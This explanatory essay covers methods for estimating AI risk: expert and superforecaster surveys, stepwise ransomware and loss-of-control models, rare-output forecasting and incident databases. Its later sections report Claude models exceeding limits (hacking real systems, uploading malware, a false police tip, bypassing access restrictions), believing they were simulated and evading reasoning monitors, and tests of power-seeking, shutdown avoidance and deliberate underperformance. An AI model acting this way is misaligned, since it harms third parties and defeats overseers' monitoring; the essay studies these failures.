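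A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so it isn't surprising that the Delphi figure is much higher than the others. That figure is harder to reconcile with the panel's answers about an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens at all, has an even chance of happening by 2035 and about a one-in-four chance by 2031. A quarter of 62% is about 15%. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to a single risk, even though their threshold was 20,000 times as high for deaths and the same for money.

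The two answers could be consistent if the Delphi experts were mostly thinking of harm to democracy or privacy, or of losses that build up over many incidents. Otherwise, the Delphi group was considerably more pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that domain experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters.

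The panel's experts put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The forecasters explained that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The institute summarises the difference as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. These forecasts are conditional, so combining them into a single probability requires an estimate of how likely rapid progress is.

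The people who run such surveys can also misunderstand the wording. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report on the panel because of an error over a question that involved predicting other people's answers, according to its *Introducing LEAP*. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in detail.

### How the forecasters did on questions that have resolved

The 2022 tournament also included short-range questions, partly to find out whether the most accurate forecasters held different views on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four of these were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

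| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters also underestimated progress the most in an earlier series of contests from 2021 to 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). They still did so in the contests' second year, after AI researchers' forecasts had improved.

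The superforecasters' view of AI progress explains part of their disagreement with the AI experts about extinction risk. After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen once such AI existed. Benchmark scores don't settle that question, so they don't show that the superforecasters underestimated the danger of AI.

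Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Experts were more accurate on AI, but not on subjects such as green hydrogen, whose cost both groups expected to fall faster than it did. Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat members of the public, but they failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

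The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Few of the 38 questions were about AI, so the comparison could have missed a modest relationship. But so far the tournament results give no reason to prefer either the experts' 3% estimate of the risk from AI or the superforecasters' 0.38%.

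Forecasts of AI progress have become more accurate since then. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The forecast for OSWorld, which tests computer use, was 60%, and the best score was 72.6%. For the cybersecurity test Cybench, the forecast was 62% and the best score was 82%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* concludes that the previous year's forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

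### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that you can't tell from a track record whether a forecaster overestimates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters. F always states the true probability of an event. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make about 100 million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

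They use the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A higher score is better. Let ε be G's minimum of 0.01. F and G differ only on events with a true probability *p* below ε. F's average lead on such an event is

*p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − ε)] ≈ *p* ln(*p*/ε) + ε − *p*.

Averaging this over all values of *p* from 0 to ε gives ε/4, or 0.0025. Only one event in 100 has a probability that low, so F's average lead over all events is ε²/4, or 0.000025.

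F will reliably come out ahead only if there are enough events for this lead to outweigh luck. If L is the average lead per event and V is the variance of the difference between the two scores, the number needed for a 95% chance is about

N = 1.645² × V/L² ≈ 2.7 V/L².

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G forecast different events, so one of them may score better only because she was luckier on her toss-ups. Each score has a variance of 0.25, so V is 0.5 and N is about two billion. Their own rough estimate, 1/ε⁴, leaves out the constants and gives 100 million.

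But a tournament can give everyone the same questions. F and G then give identical answers to 99 questions out of 100, so their scores on those questions are identical and luck cancels out. The remaining variance comes from the rare events and is also about ε²/4. This reduces N to about 110,000. If the organisers ask only about events with a true probability below 1%, both the lead and the variance are 100 times as large, and N falls to about 1,100.

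| Questions | Lead L | Variance V | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different for each forecaster | 0.000025 | 0.5 | 2 billion |
| Same for both | 0.000025 | 0.000025 | 110,000 |
| Same for both, all below 1% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 1,100 |

The last figure makes intuitive sense because, with 1,100 events, F expects five or six to happen and G expects 11, a difference large enough to test. The formula's answer is slightly too low when so few events happen, and an exact calculation gives about 1,400. Using the same questions for both forecasters reduces the number of forecasts needed even more with the Brier score, which uses squared errors. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the Brier score would need about a trillion forecasts. With shared questions, it needs only about 80,000.

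So overestimates of small risks are detectable in principle, but they are harder to detect when the lowest probability a forecaster will give is smaller. Detecting a forecaster who never goes below 1 in 10,000 would take over 100,000 questions about events rarer than that. Real forecasters also make other errors, which would add noise.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who says 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens. They suggest that someone who is unsure will therefore choose the upper end of her range. But as they say in a footnote, the score rewards reporting the average. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, the average is about 0.5%. This is thousands of times higher than the lower figure, but it is the correct probability given what she knows.

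Finding enough suitable questions is the harder problem. To test forecasts of AI catastrophe, organisers would need more than a thousand questions about unlikely events that resemble such a catastrophe, and the outcomes would have to be known within a few years. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions on all subjects. The events would also have to be largely independent, and events involving AI might not be, since one unexpected advance could change many of the outcomes.

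Questions that are easy to resolve often have little to do with catastrophe. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people gave a combined 96% chance that AI would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

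The answers to questions more closely related to AI catastrophe depend heavily on the exact wording. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this didn't count, because the models had already been released.

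## Step-by-step risk models of AI harm

Participants in surveys and tournaments mostly estimate the final probability directly. Some researchers instead break AI harm into steps, as reactor engineers do with accidents, then ask experts about each step and combine the answers.

Some of these models deal with misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, such as breaking into company networks. Others deal with loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people running them. Misuse models are more developed because crime statistics already exist.

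### From a scenario to a yearly loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, set out a six-stage method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

The researchers first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. In cybersecurity, their categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep those that are realistic, common in past data and likely to become easier with AI.

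Next they split each scenario into factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The modellers calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of getting through each step, such as entering a network and then gaining wider access to it. They include a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. Smaller steps are easier for experts to judge, but if each expert pictures a different attack, the combined estimate may not describe any real one.

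The third stage is to estimate a baseline value for every factor, assuming AI gives attackers no useful help. The modellers base these estimates on industry reports, police data and past cases, and an outside specialist reviews them. To test this review, they once sent a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. The test covered only one reviewer, but it is easy to run and other panels could copy it.

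The fourth stage is to choose evidence of what AI can do. The modellers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and rank the tasks by difficulty. They want benchmarks that the best AI systems can't yet complete, because a test that every system passes can't be used to compare them.

Experts then estimate the uplift, meaning how much AI changes each factor. They estimate what the factor would be if attackers had full access to an AI system and a certain task were the hardest it could reliably solve. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. An earlier pilot by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used one benchmark in this way. In its example, an expert learns that an AI system can solve a particular puzzle and adds 5% to the chance that an attacker manages to create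 malware. The full method follows the IDEA protocol, so experts discuss their first answers and then revise them privately.

In the last stage, a computer turns each expert's best guesses and ranges into probability curves. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many thousands of times gives a distribution for the yearly damage. Every expert counts equally, whereas the classical model would weight them by their answers to seed questions.

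### Ransomware against small companies

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, gangs of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal data, lock the computers and demand a ransom.

The baseline has 10 gangs, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these gives $102 million a year. Most of the damage from each success is the cost of recovery, about $650,000. The ransom adds an average of $165,000 across all victims, including the 70% who don't pay.

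The modellers checked this baseline against reported ransoms. Their figures imply that each gang collects about $2.1 million a year. At the same income per person, the roughly 3,000 people in this business would collect about $600 million, compared with the $813 million reported for 2024. The check can't show that each factor is right, because an overestimate of the number of attempts could cancel out an underestimate of their success. But it would probably have revealed a tenfold error in the income estimate.

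The evidence about AI came from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). The table shows the estimates for the best AI systems of October 2025 and for a hypothetical system that can solve every task in both benchmarks. Each cell gives the most likely value, then the 5th to 95th percentile range. These estimates come from language models playing the part of experts.

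| Factor | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.7m ($0.3m–$1.8m) | $0.8m ($0.4m–$1.5m) |
| Total yearly damage, with ransoms | $103m ($9m–$1,700m) | $196m ($30m–$2,900m) |

The figures for the AI of 2025 aren't comparable with the baseline, because the baseline multiplies single best guesses, while the figures in the table are the peaks of very lopsided distributions. So although $103 million is almost the same as the baseline, and the chance of success fell from 6.4% to 1.6%, this doesn't show that AI made no difference. Multiplying the most likely value of each step gives an 11% chance of success, or 3.7% if the victim's decision to pay counts as a step. The simulated peak is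 lower than either because a product of several uncertain numbers is usually small and occasionally very large.

Murray and colleagues therefore compared averages with averages. On that measure, the AI of 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. According to the simulated experts, AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, and cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average even if the best guess stays the same. So part of the apparent fall comes from how the simulated experts express uncertainty. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

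The column for 2025 also went out of date quickly. It assumes a system that solves 55% of Cybench, but by the end of that year the best score was 82%. Once AI systems solve nearly all of a benchmark, the modellers need a harder one and a new round of questions.

### Links between the factors

The models mostly treat the factors as independent, although more criminals would probably join in if attacks succeeded more often. Suppose the number of gangs is equally likely to be 5 or 20, each gang makes 200 attempts a year, and the chance that an attempt succeeds is equally likely to be 3% or 12%. If the number of gangs and the chance of success are unrelated, the average is about 188 successful attacks a year. If the high values always occur together, the average is 255, or 36% more.

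In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the modellers say they left out links between factors because experts would have to estimate even more numbers. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the number of possible pairwise links grows quickly, from ten for five factors to 45 for ten. The simulation still preserves some of these links by taking all its values from one expert at a time, since an expert who gives high figures for one factor may do so for others.

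An error in the benchmark scores would affect every factor at once, just as a flood can disable all of a reactor's backup generators. Scores could be too low because AI systems deliberately do badly on a test or because testers fail to elicit their full abilities. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would have more influence than any other parameter if they added it to their models.

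Other simplifications raise the estimates. The models assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't improve their own methods in response.

In its current form, the method is better suited to estimating the cost of ordinary crime than the chance of a disaster. Its most serious gap for catastrophes is that the range of $9 million to $1.7 billion describes uncertainty about the *average* yearly damage and doesn't show how bad a single year could be. If a few attacks cause most of the damage, experts have to account for those rare cases mentally when they estimate an average, and people do this badly. The researchers recommend modelling extreme events separately, and accept that decision makers may prefer an exceedance probability to an expected loss.

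### Language models as stand-in experts

The ransomware model has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them. One such model can take up to a month of part-time work. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The workload may have affected the answers. One expert gave a figure one-third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

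*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, who also reported that few people know both a field such as biological weapons and how AI systems work in practice. They thought meaningful estimates need both kinds of knowledge. Some participants suggested using superforecasters, but it is unclear whether their skill extends to judging how much an AI system would help with one technical step of an attack.

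Language models are a much cheaper alternative to human experts. For the cyber study, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five expert profiles and asked it the same kinds of questions. The human experts had answered questions only about ransomware against small companies, so the simulated experts supplied the uplift estimates for the other eight scenarios.

In the ransomware scenario, where the two sets of answers can be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences multiply, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage was sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a smaller uplift for an AI system that could solve harder tasks, which makes little sense because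 that system could solve all the easier ones too.

The five profiles agreed with one another more than the humans did. This is weak evidence that they were right, because the same language model produced the estimates for all five and its mistakes would appear in every profile. A second round of estimates made no significant difference, whereas discussion often changes human answers.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tested panels of language models by having them estimate known results on three cybersecurity benchmarks. Their estimates had correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with the true values. In one comparison with two human panels, the language models' estimates were closer to one panel's than the two human panels' estimates were to each other. These results are encouraging, but correlation measures only whether estimates rise and fall with the true values. An estimator that always gave half the right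 answer would have a correlation of 1. The ransomware comparison suggests that language models and people disagree about how large the values are, and nobody knows the true values there, so the humans could be the ones who are wrong.

Jackson and colleagues also worry that AI systems would be estimating the danger from systems like themselves. A more capable system might recognise how its answers would be used and slant them. Policymakers may also be less willing to trust a simulated panel than a human one, even if its record is as good. The researchers favour combining the two, with people checking the language models' estimates. In the cyber study, one specialist checked all the simulated values for implausible ones.

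### Carlsmith's six steps to loss of control

Researchers broke loss of control into steps well before they had detailed models of misuse. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a report that split the argument for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI before 2070 into six premises. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
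|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan and act strategically, at an affordable cost | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
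| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives about 5%. Carlsmith revised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022. As in any event tree, small changes multiply, so raising the probability of each of the first five premises by 15%, for example from 40% to 46%, doubles the result.

### Why uncertain steps make a low median

Carlsmith's calculation uses a single probability for each premise. A range would better reflect what is known, and multiplying ranges changes the result, as it did in the ransomware model.

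Suppose someone knows so little about six steps that every probability from 0 to 1 seems equally likely for each, and the six probabilities are independent. The average for each step is 50%, so the average of the product is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. The median of the product is much lower, at 0.34%. For each step, −ln(*p*) follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the sum of six such values has a median of 5.67, which corresponds to a product of exp(−5.67). The product is below its average in 76% of cases, because a few cases in which all six steps are likely pull the average up.

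If most combinations of probabilities that fit our knowledge lead to a low risk, the world is probably safer than multiplying a single estimate for each step suggests. This conclusion depends heavily on the steps being unrelated.

Many of the steps probably depend on the same unknown, such as how hard it is to control a very capable AI system. In the extreme case, one unknown probability *p* applies to all six steps, and the chance of catastrophe is *p*⁶. If *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that chance averages 1/7, or 14%, and has a median of 1.6%.

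| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated steps | 1.6% | 0.34% |
| Six steps with the same unknown probability | 14% | 1.6% |

A forecaster can allow for this without a simulation by giving each step a higher probability than the one before, because each step that happens is a reason to expect the next. The probabilities for the six steps are then 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7, as Laplace's rule of succession gives after an unbroken run of events. Their product is 1/7. Each of Carlsmith's premises is conditional on the earlier ones, so in principle his numbers already include the effect. In practice, it's hard to imagine that several disasters have already happened and then judge how surprising the next one would be.

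The other objection is that decisions depend on the average, which is the correct probability given what a person knows. Suppose a safety measure is worthwhile if the risk is above 1%. With six unrelated steps, the average of 1.6% justifies the measure, even though the risk is below 1% in about 68% of cases.

The spread still matters when there is time to learn more before deciding. If research showed that one of the six steps had a probability of 10%, the average would drop from 1.6% to 0.3%, and the measure would no longer be worthwhile. At 90%, the average would rise to 2.8%. The median of 0.34% is therefore a reason to find out whether the risk is high or low, but not to act as if it were 0.34%.

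### Checking the models against events

Murray and colleagues say their ransomware model implies that attacks per gang will rise substantially once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, enough for security companies to notice. If AI systems reach that point and no rise appears, something in the model is wrong. A rise would not clearly confirm the model, because attackers, defenders and AI systems all change at once, and the rise could have other causes.

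Experiments can test single steps more cleanly. In an uplift study, researchers measure how well people do a task with and without an AI system's help. They can then compare the difference with what the experts predicted. But the baseline is getting harder to measure. Jackson and colleagues note that criminals are building AI into their ordinary work, so few attacks will soon be carried out without it.

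For rarer kinds of misuse, even the baseline is a matter of judgement. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters of the risk of human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems had several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. These estimates correspond to return periods of about 330 and 67 years. By the rule of three, even 80 years without such an epidemic would show only that the rate was below 3.7% a year, which is consistent with both estimates.

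Models of loss of control have no baseline, because there is no earlier rate at which humanity lost control to something other than AI. Cybersecurity also has a standard public catalogue of the steps attackers take, MITRE ATT&CK, which the ransomware model is based on. Loss of control has no similar catalogue, so two modellers may divide the problem differently.

As AI develops, people will be able to check some of Carlsmith's premises, including that strategic AI systems are affordable and that companies want to use them. If both became certain, his original total would rise only from 5% to about 10%. The remaining factor of ten comes from the four later premises, and the last two in particular can't be observed before it is too late.

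### What laws and companies ask for

In other industries, regulators set numerical limits on how often failures may happen. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely happen less than once per billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

No AI rule that Jackson and colleagues describe sets a limit of this kind. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act calls for companies with the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods, but it doesn't define these methods, and researchers don't agree on what they are. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, defined by a threshold of more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't set an acceptable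 probability for them. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

Companies' own frameworks mostly use thresholds for what an AI system can do. If tests show that it would give "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, for example, the company has to add safeguards. A threshold like this doesn't include an estimate of how likely an attack is, so nobody can use it to calculate how much the safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are enough.

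Current risk models couldn't fill this gap even if a law required it. California's threshold applies to single events, whereas the ransomware model adds up the damage from many small attacks over a year. The nine cyber scenarios also cover only part of the danger, and participants at the workshop thought such models may give only a lower bound on the total. A company would need an upper bound to show that an AI system is safe enough to release.

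Choosing between defences requires a less accurate model than estimating the yearly damage does. Two models can give very different estimates of the damage even when the same measure reduces it most in both. Similarly, a fault tree can identify a reactor's weakest part even when its estimate of the total risk is wrong.

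## Rates measured in AI systems and incident records

Researchers can test a language model as many times as their budget allows, which geologists can't do with a volcano. Companies and journalists also record cases in which AI systems have caused harm or come close to it. The test results and incident records contain smaller failures but no catastrophes, and researchers have begun to use these failures to estimate how often worse ones might happen.

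### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release. Users may then send it billions a day. If 1,000 test queries produce no harmful answer, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 1,000, which would still allow three million harmful answers to a billion queries.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same test by measuring each query's chance of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and answer it on the thousandth. The researchers can calculate the elicitation probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each word of a particular answer or, with more computation, estimate it by repeating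 the query hundreds of times.

Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the researchers use extreme value theory to extrapolate from them. They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*),

which has no upper limit even though *p* can't exceed 1. They then assume that the scores have an exponential tail, fit it to the ten highest scores in the test, and extend it. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, this amounts to assuming that

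−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where the fit supplies C and k.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000. As Q rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Under the formula, −ln Q falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries.

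| One query in | has an elicitation probability above | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

A developer could therefore see no harmful answers in the test and still forecast that the worst of a million queries would produce one about once in 15 attempts.

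To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, meant to extract instructions for making that substance. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, extrapolating by up to about three orders of magnitude. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

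The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. In absolute terms the errors averaged less than 0.02, so in most of the large misses the forecast and actual probabilities were probably both tiny. Such errors still matter when there are many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

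The researchers also tried the method on misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions like those a business might give a model, and forecast the probability that the worst of these would lead the model to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was only 0.05, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and its answers might not match what it would do with real tools.

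### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often random inputs would make a small language model produce one particular word, when the probability was too low to measure by random sampling. They tested two kinds of method. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the word, then corrects for the bias the search introduces. The other kind fits a probability curve to the model's internal values and extends it to rarer cases. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both outperformed random sampling.

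Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both the search and curve-fitting approaches for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The search often finds no input that triggers the event, so the estimate is zero. The best curve-fitting method mostly overestimates the probabilities of the rarest events because it treats parts of the model's internal state as independent.

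Their alternative breaks the rare event into stages, much as an event tree does. At each stage, it keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the word and generates new ones near them. If one state in ten passes each stage, nine stages reach one in a billion. The new method was often more accurate, but the method that overestimates did better when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily, as a safety auditor might want to. Their models had at most four layers, so these results are still far from an estimate of how often a commercial model would help someone build a weapon.

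### When the test differs from use

Jones and colleagues took their test and later queries from the same source, so only the number of queries changed. Real users ask for new things as they learn what a model can do, and people who want to misuse it change their wording when it refuses. Forecasting for a billion queries from a test of 1,000 would also extend the curve by six orders of magnitude, about twice as far as the researchers checked.

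Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, tested what happens when the questions change. Wang asked 21 language models 10,000 factual questions and scored each error from 0.5, for a slight imprecision, to 4, for a confident invention. Seismologists describe the number N of earthquakes of at least magnitude *m* with the formula

log₁₀ N = a − b × *m*,

and Wang fitted the same formula to the errors, with severity in place of magnitude. Errors on easy questions then served to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The prediction was much too low for 17 of the 21 models and much too high for none. The slope b was about the same for both sets of questions, but harder questions made errors of every severity more common, and the easy questions gave no sign of how much more common.

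A model may also behave differently when it seems to be in a test. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined four incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during hacking exercises. A configuration mistake had connected the exercises to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

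Anthropic later recreated such a situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do so on the real internet. If a model instead behaves well because it detects a test, the test would understate its rate of harmful actions.

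### What incident databases leave out

The AI Incident Database records cases in which an AI system contributed to harm or nearly did, according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025). *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that a case must pass to enter a public database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise that AI was responsible, and a record must survive. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must collect the report, and the case must fit the database's definition of an incident.

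The chances of passing each filter multiply. If half of the cases that reach each of the six filters pass it, the database will contain 1.6% of all cases. A dramatic case with a 90% chance of passing each filter has a 53% chance of getting in, 34 times as high.

AI incidents are under-recorded, as eruptions are, but the gap is harder to correct because no part of the AI record is known to be complete. The missing cases may also be serious. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a reportable event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, argues that reliance on the media gives too much weight to large, English-speaking companies.

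*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests calculating bounds on the true number of cases when the share that goes unreported is unknown. If a database holds 100 cases and between 10% and 90% of all cases are missing from it, the true number is between 111 and 1,000.

Estimating a trend in the rate of incidents requires a measure of use as well as a count of incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems, describes an index of incidents built from databases, company disclosures and lawsuits, and another of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year, while use grew about 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% in two years (1 − (2/4.5)²).

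Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy, and the period too short, for strong conclusions. If the share of incidents that become public had fallen to a fifth of its earlier level, the same decline would appear without any improvement in safety. Even if AI has become safer per use, the yearly number of incidents roughly quadrupled. The worst cases also became more serious, from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

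Attempts to fit severity curves to AI incidents, such as Freitas-Groff's, have made little progress. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) had more success with cyber events in general, finding a power law plausible and events ten times as large about 5.5 times rarer. AI incident databases mix many kinds of harm, so there is less reason to expect a single curve to fit them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes AI incident analysis as still at an early stage, with most work examining what causes incidents rather than forecasting how often they will occur.

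### Near misses in a company's own logs

Companies can search their own logs for incidents that the press has not reported. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, so they are closer to near misses than to accidents.

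In one case, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, and then found it marked as spam in the site's records.

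One of the four hacking incidents took even longer to find. It happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search missed a set of test runs with internet access. A month with no recorded incidents may therefore have had some that haven't been found yet.

The worst cases may also be among the hardest to detect. Anthropic was most concerned about the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model uploaded malicious software that 15 real systems installed. New monitors that the company tried out, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed this incident because the reasoning presented everything as simulated. A record of AI failures could therefore be missing its most serious entries, whereas large eruptions leave more durable deposits than small ones.

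### Three denominators

To turn cases into a rate, analysts also need to know how many times the same thing could have happened. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%.

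The table compares this with the September assessment, which used logs of individual runs.

| Harmful runs | Runs searched | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 43 runs of the UK exercise | 1 in 5 |
| 6 | 141,000 hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet | 1 in 23,500 |
| 7 | 481 million logs of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |

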